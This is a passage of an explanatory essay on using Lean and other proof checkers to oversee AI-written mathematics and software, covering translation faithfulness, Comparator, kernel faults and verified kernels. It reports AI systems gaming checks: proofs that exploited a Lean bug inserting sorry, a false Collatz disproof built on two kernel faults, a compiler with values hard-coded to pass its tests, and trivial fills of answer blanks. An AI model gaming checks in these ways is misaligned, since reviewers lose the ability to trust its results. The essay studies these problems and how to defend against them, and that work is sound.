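Here χ is a function that falls from 1 inside the ball to 0 far outside, B measures the size of w in that region, and A measures how fast w varies there. The last terms agree once C/R is multiplied out, but the first terms differ, and only the Lean version involves A. The paper bounds B in terms of A but not A in terms of B, so there is no obvious way to derive the paper's estimate from Lean's.

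The methods differ too. Both proofs recover pressure from velocity using operators called Riesz transforms. The paper cites a general theorem to control them. The code needs only an easier special case, which it combines with an inequality that bounds a function by its derivative. This step introduces A. The AI system may have chosen this route to avoid formalizing the cited theorem. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's holds at almost every time.

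Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's written proof is right, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Their conclusion is correct for these two passages, but the code can still be evidence for the written proof. Where a Lean lemma matches the paper's, it confirms that the paper's lemma is true, even if the proofs differ. Bastounis and colleagues looked closely at only two passages and don't estimate how much of the paper matches. They also think substantial mismatches are very likely in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they haven't examined that proof in detail.

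### Can any program translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also have a theorem about the limits of translation, which they summarize by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". Their example starts with a numbered list of all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables. An author picks number e on the list, p, and writes, roughly:

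> Let n be the least natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The equation holds for any number r, but r may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no least n without a solution. On their account, this text has no faithful translation, and a good translator should refuse to give one. An AI system could still produce code that compiles. Mathlib's operation for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code would set n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would confirm that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

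To refuse in the right cases, a translator has to decide whether n exists. For k ≥ 9, no program can do this for every polynomial on the list. The proof uses the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem. For any program, there is a polynomial in nine unknowns that has a solution at n exactly when the program halts on input n. The least n without a solution therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a program halts on one given input, could not decide this for all programs.

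The Solvability Complexity Index measures how hard a problem is by counting the limits, one inside another, needed to solve it. The halting problem has index 1. A computer can run the program and answer "no" until it halts, which gives the right answer in the long run, but nobody can tell when the answer has become final. Deciding whether n exists has index 2. Bastounis and colleagues obtain a problem with index l, for every l ≥ 2, by adding more alternating layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of n. A translator that handled all these texts would have to solve problems with arbitrarily high index, so its task has an infinite index.

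The theorem applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or say that none exists. It does not apply to one that may also answer "I don't know", and they accept that a trustworthy translator will sometimes have to give that answer.

The translator must also settle whether everything in the text exists. An ordinary AI translator could instead record existence as a proof obligation, as Naproche does, and leave it unproved:

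```
Γ  ⊢  for some n, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution
```

This is easy to write down, although deciding whether it is true is uncomputable. The same goes for statements of arithmetic in general. People have been stating and proving them for centuries, even though no program can decide them all.

Finally, the theorem is about the worst case in an infinite family of texts. In an ordinary paper, an author who defines a number is supposed to show that it exists, unless its existence is routine. The theorem would still hold if AI systems had translated every published paper faithfully, so it provides very little evidence about how often they mistranslate papers. Meta's textbooks and the audit of *Formal Conjectures* are better evidence.

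The example is a useful warning about default values. Authors sometimes refer to things that may not exist, such as the minimum in the Bayesian learning paper. Gemini exposed that gap, but a translation that used a default value could have hidden it.

### What Lean settles and what it leaves open

If the final formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof establishes the theorem, whatever the paper contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept this reply to their argument, and it is strong for Navier–Stokes. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the formal statement already in the collection and changed only technical details such as imports and notation, so the company could not have adapted the statement to suit its proof.

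The statement also follows the official text of the Millennium Problem, which lists four alternatives and requires a proof of any one. The description of OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, identifies the results as alternatives C and D. In both, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. C concerns fluid filling all of space, with bounded energy, and D a periodic version.

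Even when a translation is faithful, people can disagree about the problem itself. In a September Scientific American article, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". The loophole is presumably the outside force, since alternatives A and B, which assert that smooth solutions always exist, are about fluids with no outside force. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the official problem should have been.

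The paper's intermediate claims also remain unchecked wherever the code proves something else. This matters because mathematicians often reuse a lemma or a method from a paper rather than its main theorem. For example, Lean checks the bound in Lemma 8.6 only with five derivatives, so someone who needs it with four has to check the paper's argument. Few readers will know which claims have been checked unless the paper links each lemma to the formal theorem that supports it and points out any differences.

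Bastounis and colleagues worry that people may accept a wrong written proof of an important theorem because Lean has accepted a different proof. Readers would then misunderstand why the theorem is true, and future AI models would train on the faulty text. They also warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it, which is too strong for theorems. A mistranslated theorem with a valid proof is still true as stated in Lean, so formal results that use it remain valid. A mistranslated definition does more damage because it changes the meaning of every later statement that uses it.

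The risk to written proofs may grow as authors begin to produce the formal proof first. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form they can explain to others. Someone then has to translate the formal proof into prose, and Lean would not catch an error in that translation because it checks only the code.

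## Proof checkers as oversight of AI-written mathematics

Proof checkers are an attractive way to supervise AI systems because a reviewer can accept a theorem without trusting the AI or following its argument. The reviewer only has to judge the theorem's statement and definitions, the axioms, and the checker's kernel.

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, an object that lets one party quickly check another's claim. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years, but anyone who is given them can check them by multiplying them together. Similarly, a person, a tactic or an AI system can search for a Lean proof by any method, since the kernel checks only the result.

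The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed that a proof written by an AI system should not count as a proof until a proof assistant has verified it. Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, put the proposal to other Lean users. Timothy Chow worried about a double standard, since nobody asks the same of human authors. Riehl answered that the higher standard is deliberate. A human proof has more evidence behind it than the text contains, because people can often supply missing arguments, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake.

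Chow also doubted that anyone could clearly separate human proofs from AI proofs, and expected people to lie about using AI if admitting it meant months of formalization. The incentive to lie is now weaker for those with access to the best systems, since GPT-6 Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Terence Tao suggested a compromise: authors would formalize only the most intricate part of a paper and justify the lemmas it relies on in the traditional way.

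### Long arguments with an error nobody can find

Research on AI debate gives another reason to prefer a checker to a reader. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge, who may know much less than either, picks the winner. The method relies on the honest system pointing to a mistake small enough for the judge to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail when a dishonest system uses an obfuscated argument, which has many plausible steps and at least one error. The honest system may be sure that the argument is wrong without knowing where. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a step picked at random has a 0.1% chance of exposing the error. The judge can't reject all such arguments either, because a sound argument can be just as long.

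A proof checker's kernel checks every step of a formal derivation, so nobody has to choose which steps to inspect. It rejects an invalid step wherever it occurs, such as the cancellation of a − b in the false proof that 1 = 2, which divides by zero because a = b.

Proof checking works only for claims that people can state formally and derive from acceptable axioms, such as the unit distance conjecture. It can't establish that "this training method produces honest models", because there is no agreed formal definition of honesty and no agreed set of axioms about what training does. Even in mathematics, a mistake in the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups could be as hard to find as a bad step in an obfuscated argument.

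Some researchers nevertheless want to base guarantees of AI safety on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that provides a proof or other certificate that an AI system meets the specification. In the simplest case, the verifier would have to establish a sequent like this:

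```
model of the world, description of the AI system  ⊢  the outcome is safe
```

The main objection is that a checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model is true. Suppose someone proves that a machine for making DNA will refuse every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The proof does not show that the list is complete, or that nobody can assemble something dangerous from harmless pieces. A cautious model can cover many ways the world might behave, but people still have to judge whether it covers enough.

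Proof is more promising for components that people have designed. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* mentions NOVA, a hypervisor that the company BlueRock specified and proved correct. A hypervisor keeps virtual machines on one computer separate, and people can describe what it should do far more exactly than they can describe human society.

### Buzzard's four questions

For mathematics, Buzzard's post on Xena sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

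1. Does the formal statement match the written one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Does an independent kernel accept it?

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes what happened when a website put these questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own claims:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Statement | Thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove |
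| Compilation | Two files no longer compiled with the newest Lean release |
| Axioms | Eight theorems used an axiom missing from the site's published lists |
| Independent kernel | Six kernels accepted all 26 files |

The kernels found no errors, and most of the problems were in what people had written about the theorems. This pattern is plausible, though one small site isn't representative. The site has since fixed all of the problems.

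Compiling someone else's Lean code is itself risky, because tactics are programs and a Lean file can include new ones that run during compilation. Buzzard put the Fermat code in an isolated sandbox before trying to compile it, since AI-generated code could in theory delete all the files on a computer. Lean's manual warns that a malicious project can compromise the user's system, after which no further check can be trusted.

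The axioms Lean lists for a theorem can change even when the written proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem that if Lean's computed test finds that m has remainder 0 on division by 2, then the remainder is 0. Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms for it, and Lean 4.36.0 adds choice because it finds a different proof of a routine fact about equality. The addition is harmless, since choice is one of the three standard axioms, but anyone publishing an axiom list should name the release that produced it.

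The axiom list can also catch invalid proofs. Niels Voss gives a history of such cases in the thread that Rute (2025) started, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. In April 2025 a Lean user noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid. They relied on a bug in an old release of Lean that sometimes inserted `sorry` without a warning when a search for a proof failed. Listing the proofs' axioms would have revealed the `sorry`. An AI system can exploit such a bug without intending to deceive. If its training rewards every proof that Lean accepts, it also rewards exploiting bugs that make Lean accept invalid ones.

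Other proofs contain calculations too slow for the kernel. Lean can run a compiled program instead and accept its answer, but users must then trust the compiler as well. Recent releases record each such calculation as an extra axiom. Harmonic, an AI company, used this method in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison checked the uses by hand and concluded they were fine. Rute does not rule out extra axioms, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

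The list doesn't rule out deliberate cheating. In 2023 Jannis Limperg showed that a program running inside Lean could produce a proof of a false statement without anything suspicious appearing in the list. Voss believes this led to lean4checker, a tool that sends the stored proofs through the kernel again without rerunning the tactics. It catches many tricks of this kind, but it uses the same kernel, so it can miss errors caused by a fault in that kernel. Buzzard therefore asks for an independent kernel in his last question. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

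### Comparator and statements fixed in advance

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category and recommends always checking such proofs with a tool called Comparator.

Comparator needs two files. The reviewer writes a challenge file with the statement and leaves out the proof. The AI system supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. A very easy example:

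```
-- Challenge, written by the reviewer
theorem bigger : ∃ n : Nat, 37 < n := sorry

-- Solution, written by the AI system
theorem bigger : ∃ n : Nat, 37 < n := ⟨38, by decide⟩
```

Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result to a plain format. The tool then compares the two statements and every definition they use, which would expose a solution that looks right but has changed the meaning of `<` or of addition. Next, Comparator checks that the proof uses only axioms on a list the reviewer has approved. Finally, it runs everything through Lean's kernel and, if the reviewer asks, through nanoda.

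The result is reliable only if the files that the challenge imports are trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and at least one of the kernels used is correct. The reviewer also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because doing so could have altered the challenge file. If these conditions hold, Comparator settles Buzzard's questions about compilation, axioms and kernels.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the written one. Rute wants the Lean community to prepare challenge files for many open problems, so that everyone has the same formal statement to work from before a proof arrives. OpenAI's use of the existing Navier–Stokes statement in *Formal Conjectures* shows the advantage of this. Chow points out that it works much better for a well-known conjecture than for a new lemma in a preprint, where an average referee would find it very hard to tell whether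 the formal and written versions agree.

A challenge file is little help if it contains the wrong theorem. The Lean code for OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture covers only a corollary and is in a folder named `ComparatorChallenges`. Comparator can confirm that a solution proves the corollary, but it can't detect that the paper's claims go further.

Comparator also can't judge answers that the AI system has to supply itself. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a blank P and requiring a proof of:

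```
RiemannHypothesis ↔ P
```

The arrow means that each side implies the other. The reviewer expects "true" or "false" for P, but a system could fill in `RiemannHypothesis` itself, which would make the proof trivial. Reservoir therefore says that a person or another program must always examine solutions with such blanks.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In the summer of 2026, a false proof got past both kernels that Comparator uses. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found one that doesn't.

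On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the fault. Such a fault has nothing to do with Collatz in particular, because anything follows from `False`:

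```
from   Γ ⊢ False
infer  Γ ⊢ A        (A can be any statement)
```

Lean's developers proposed a repair within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. An author writing ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the fault by accident, because Lean checks such definitions before they reach the kernel. Only a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel could exploit it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the fault could be exploited even through Comparator.

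nanoda did not have the same fault, but it had a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and Bailey's program had a correction about a week before Gopinathan's report. The false proof took advantage of both faults at once, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests another explanation, that models had just become strong enough to find faults like these.

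A second kernel helps less against deliberate attacks than a simple calculation suggests. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, independently of each other, both would accept only one in a million. But an AI system searching for a proof that both kernels accept is not picking bad proofs at random. It can combine two separate faults, as the Collatz proof did. The second kernel still makes the attack harder, because the system has to find both faults.

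### Further faults and the new kernels

AI systems found several other faults that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it on July 22, three days before Kumar's release, and it did not affect Comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more. It found several programming mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But in a later case that the Lean Language Reference describes, both the kernel and nanoda accepted a false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, another kernel, would have rejected it. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September 14, reports repairs to three faults found by AI testing.

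This record leaves the kernel's reliability today uncertain, because each repair removes a fault but a run of discoveries suggests that more remain. Lean's developers have responded by adding more kernels and proving some of them correct.

De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced on October 15 that Lean would include four kernels besides the official one. A single command now checks a project with all of them:

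| Kernel | Written in | Proof of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Rust | None announced |
| lean4lean | Lean | Unfinished, expected within months |
| con-leche | Lean | Proved consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | Proved to follow con-leche's checking algorithm |

Mario Carneiro started lean4lean so that people could prove things about a Lean kernel in Lean itself. Its design closely follows that of the official kernel, so it had the Collatz fault too. The unfinished proof about lean4lean did not yet cover the faulty part of the program. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed the fault, because the statement it required would have been false.

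Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that the definitions and theorems can all be true together when interpreted as statements about sets. `False` can't be true in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like those of the summer. Con-leche also checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

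The proof has to assume that the set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so any proof of this kind needs an outside assumption. Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) later proved that Lean and this set theory can prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, so trusting Lean's logic on such statements requires exactly as much as trusting this set theory.

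The official kernel checked the proof of con-leche's consistency, so an undiscovered fault in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. But the faults of 2026 required unusual constructions that a proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain, and other kernels can recheck the proof. People also have to read the consistency theorem and its definitions, as they would for any other AI-written theorem.

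Con-leche's proof covers only its source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or in the code for handling large numbers could still make the running program give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof is much less likely to pass both checkers than to pass one. Users still have to trust Aeneas to represent the Rust program correctly, and a fault in the hardware or in the exported file they read could affect both programs.

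The size of AI-written proofs is a more immediate problem. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of running external kernels won't scale to developments of this size. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed. Until they succeed, a full set of independent checks may be hardest to get for the largest proofs.

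### Should so much be in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, thinks Lean's design is partly to blame for these faults. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) appeared two days after the report about the Collatz proof and makes two criticisms.

Lean and Isabelle differ in what their kernels contain. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, such as the definition of the natural numbers from zero and a successor. Isabelle instead derives inductive definitions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. This takes a great deal of work, which Paulson compares to breaking rocks, but a mistake in the derivation can't create a contradiction because the kernel checks every step. In Lean, a mistake in the kernel's code for inductive types can make false theorems provable. The Collatz fault was in the code for a complicated kind of inductive type.

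Paulson also objects to storing proofs. In Isabelle and related systems, theorems are a protected kind of data that programs can create only by applying the kernel's rules. Once such a system has proved a theorem, it can discard the steps. Lean keeps a complete proof term, which takes up memory. Lean's supporters value the term because another program can check it, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the original kernel missed.

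De Moura's postmortem followed two days later. In it he defends proof terms against a related suggestion, that Lean should restrict which programs can send definitions straight to the kernel, though he doesn't mention Paulson. He calls the suggestion misguided, because an attacker could also change the computer's memory or write a compiled file directly. A proof term lets a kernel check the proof in a separate process, away from any code the attacker controls. He also argues that the independent check still works, since the Collatz proof needed a different fault in each kernel.

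De Moura has the better argument about stored proofs when AI systems write the code. A protected data type is safe only while a hostile program can't tamper with the system that protects it, whereas a reviewer can check a stored proof on a clean machine with a different kernel. Selsam's results also include faults in the official kernel that nanoda caught, which Paulson had not seen. These faults came from a deliberate search rather than everyday use.

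Paulson's point about the kernel's contents is stronger than the one about storage and doesn't depend on it. Metamath, a much simpler system, keeps complete proofs and needs only a very small checker. Lean's developers seem to agree that their kernel is too complicated. Arthur Adjedj is renovating it and also working on simpler kernels, partly so that people can more easily confirm what a kernel is supposed to do.

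Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, or, as "the ultimate", a verified version of HOL Light called Candle. AI-written mathematics could not easily move to these systems, because so much of it relies on Mathlib and Tau Ceti, which somebody would have to rebuild there first.

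## AI-written code and the assumptions its proofs leave out

A theorem about Con-leche, one of Lean's new kernels, states that it never accepts a proof of `False`. People can prove theorems about other programs in the same way, but it is rarely as easy to state what the program should do. The proof also has to describe the machine that runs the program, including how its integers differ from mathematical integers.

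### How to prove a program correct

The starting point is a specification, a formal statement of what the program is supposed to do. It usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Binary search is the standard teaching example. It looks for a value x in a sorted list a[0], …, a[n−1] by comparing x with the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain it:

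```
low = 0;  high = n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2            (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < x:        low  = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > x:   high = mid − 1
    else:                 return mid
return −1
```

The precondition is that the list is in increasing order. The postcondition is that if the program returns a position i, then a[i] = x, and if it returns −1, x is not in the list.

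The number of rounds depends on the list, so a proof can't go through them one at a time. Instead the author supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every round. Here it is that 0 ≤ low, that high < n, and that if x is in the list at all, it is somewhere between positions low and high. A tool then combines the code, the specification and the invariant into proof obligations. If I stands for the invariant together with the assumption that the list is sorted, the main ones are:

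```
1.  the list is sorted           ⊢  I holds for low = 0 and high = n − 1
2.  I, low ≤ high                ⊢  low ≤ mid ≤ high
3.  I, low ≤ high, a[mid] < x    ⊢  I still holds when low becomes mid + 1
4.  I, low ≤ high, a[mid] > x    ⊢  I still holds when high becomes mid − 1
5.  I, low > high                ⊢  x is not in the list
```

Lines 1, 3 and 4 are an induction on the number of rounds. Line 2 keeps a[mid] inside the list and guarantees that the range shrinks each round, so the loop must end. The textbook proof of line 2 is that if low ≤ high, then low + high lies between 2·low and 2·high, so half of it lies between low and high.

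Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists loop invariants among the annotations that keep most developers from using verification tools, because few have the training in logic needed to write them. It describes a program that uses a language model to add them. This is safe to delegate to a model because a wrong invariant makes at least one proof obligation unprovable, and the tool reports it, though it gives no such warning when the specification is wrong.

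### The binary search error

On a computer with 32-bit integers, line 2 is false. Such integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and in Java a sum above the maximum wraps around to the negative end. Take low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000:

```
low + high            =   3,500,000,000
after wrapping        =   3,500,000,000 − 2³²  =  −794,967,296
mid                   =  −397,483,648
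```

The program then tries to read an entry at a negative position. In Java it stops with an error, and in C the result is unpredictable.

Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* (1986) used binary search to teach programmers how to prove their code correct, and its version computed the midpoint this way. Joshua Bloch, who had heard Bentley lecture on the subject, later wrote the binary search in Java's standard library with the same line. In June 2006 Bloch reported on Google's research blog that the library version had been in use for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The sum can overflow only if the list has more than about a billion entries, and nobody had lists that long in 1986 or tested with them later.

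A checker that models 32-bit integers would have raised an obligation for the addition itself, before it got to line 2:

```
I, low ≤ high  ⊢  low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647
```

This cannot be proved, because nothing in I puts a small enough limit on n. The author could add the precondition n ≤ 2³⁰, which makes low + high at most 2³¹ − 2. A better repair is to compute the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high.

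Bentley's argument was a valid proof about whole numbers, but it didn't state the type of its variables. Other written proofs, such as the proof that √2 is irrational, also leave this to the reader. A proof assistant doesn't automatically fix the omission. If someone models the program in Lean with natural numbers, which have no maximum, Lean accepts the textbook proof, but the 32-bit program the model was meant to describe still has the error.

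Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, gives a small example of the difference. A set of numbers below d, stored as one bit per number, needs d/64 machine words, rounded up. The Lean version computes this as (d + 63)/64, using natural numbers. The version for Verus, a verifier for Rust, divides first and then adds 1 if there is a remainder. With machine integers, the Lean formula could overflow. For example, if d = 200 and the integers are 8-bit, d + 63 would be 263, which wraps to 7, and the program would reserve no words instead of four.

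A checker needs an exact model of overflow, not just a ban, because overflow is sometimes harmless. Slides published by Lean (2026) use a test program that reads a number b, sets a to b, and then repeatedly adds a to itself and subtracts b. The doubling may wrap around, but subtracting b, unlike halving, undoes the wrapping, so a always ends up equal to b.

Proofs about programs that compute with real numbers can also leave out how computers round fractions. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out one person's data. Its proofs assume ideal random numbers, and Ilya Mironov broke real implementations by exploiting the rounding. The slides describe a Lean project, SampCert, that draws the noise from whole numbers instead and proves the sampling code correct in more than 12,000 lines. Amazon uses it in a data-sharing service.

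### A compression library proved correct by Claude

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the best-known AI-written program with a proof. zlib is a compression library, written in C, that a great many systems include. Kim Morrison had Claude convert it to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, lean-zip, and ran it on zlib's existing tests, which it passed. It then proved theorems about it and went on to a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first. The main theorem, in simplified notation, is:

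```
data has fewer than 1024³ bytes
    ⊢  decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

Anyone who compresses less than a gigabyte of data, at any compression level, gets the original back when they decompress the result. The size limit exists only because Claude's proof needed a bound on the number of steps, and Claude picked one that was large enough. By June, the version in Lean's slides had replaced the gigabyte limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

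The theorem covers every possible input, but it guarantees less than it seems to. If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, they would still satisfy it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the compressed data is shorter, that other programs can read it, or that the decompressor handles damaged files. Users of lean-zip also rely on the tests for compatibility with the zlib format.

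de Moura argues that a proof can't be gamed, whereas a program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests. His example is a C compiler, also written by Claude, that contained values hard-coded to pass its test suite. He is right that nobody can fit a program to a theorem about all inputs by memorizing answers. But a program can exploit a weak specification, as the copying program does. The advantage of a theorem is that a reader can see the weakness in one line, while the gaps in a test suite are hard to find.

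One way to get a stronger specification is to write a slow program that is obviously right and require the fast one to give the same results. In a talk in March 2026, de Moura gave an AI system a three-line function that changes every entry of a tree and asked for a version that works without nested function calls. The AI wrote 70 lines of code and proof, but people only have to read the three-line version. A program that merely copied its input would not meet this specification.

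### Two faults outside the proofs

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes describes having Claude test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on learning that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours and found two faults.

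One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems proved about it. A ZIP file records how large its compressed contents are, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without first checking the number against the size of the file, a check that the ordinary `unzip` program makes. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made lean-zip crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, with 64-bit integers:

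```
n = 2⁶⁴ − 1:    24 + n  =  2⁶⁴ + 23   →   23
```

The runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read up to n bytes into them. Bloch had reported the same kind of error in binary search twenty years earlier, an addition that is correct for whole numbers but can overflow in machine integers. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then. Proofs about a Lean program assume that the runtime is correct, so no theorem in lean-zip could have exposed it.

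The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which kirancodes treats as the remarkable result, but this tests the proofs less than it appears to. The unverified archive code had no memory errors either, and Claude, unaware of the theorems, credited Lean's type system, which rules out most such errors in any Lean program. Fuzzing also mainly detects crashes, while the main theorem is about correct output.

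As kirancodes recounts, a 2011 study used random programs to test C compilers, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. The study found errors in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimization passes. According to Dafny, CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

### Proofs about programs already in use

Rewriting a library in Lean doesn't make the C version safer. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a different approach, developed with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests because they came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего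 ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications. A fuzz test tries a function on many inputs, while the corresponding theorem covers all inputs up to a size limit.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The theorems hold for a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover whether the output is correct, except where the test contained an assertion about it.

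The proofs, written in Rocq, come to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET mentions about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. This is strong evidence that even a modest specification is worth having.

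Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. The RFC is a better specification than lean-zip's round trip, because a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy the round trip without producing the zlib format.

A proof about compiled code doesn't depend on trusting the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working at that level, along with being able to cover programs in any language. But the proof applies only to that compiled file. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, not RISC-V ones, and the x86 instruction set is much harder to model. Leip's company, Zellic, has published a proof for one x86 program, which it believes is the first to cover a complete run under Linux.

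### Signal and Anneal

Signal is a messaging app with more than 100 million users. On April 21, 2026, it announced Signal Shot, a joint project with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organization that develops Lean. According to Mines Paris – PSL's *A New Culture of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the project aims to verify both the encryption protocol (the rules by which two phones exchange keys and messages) and the Rust software that implements it.

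A secure protocol doesn't help if the code departs from it, and Crichton says a common failing of verification tools is that they verify a model of a system but not the system itself. To connect the protocol and the code, the project uses Aeneas, which translates Rust code into functions in Lean. Rust's compiler restricts which parts of a program may change a piece of memory at any given time. According to Lean's description of Aeneas, the translation uses these restrictions so that a person proving something about the Lean version usually doesn't have to reason about memory.

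This works for code that obeys the restrictions. Rust also lets programmers mark code as "unsafe". *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* lists what unsafe code may do that the compiler doesn't check, such as following a raw pointer (a bare memory address). Runtime Verification, the company behind *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, has used Aeneas only on safe code, and names parts of Signal's software as heavy in unsafe code. Large programs are also difficult to verify. According to Lean's slides, the running time of Lean's standard tools grows faster than the size of the program, and something as large as Signal would take too long to verify without the new framework Lean's developers are building.

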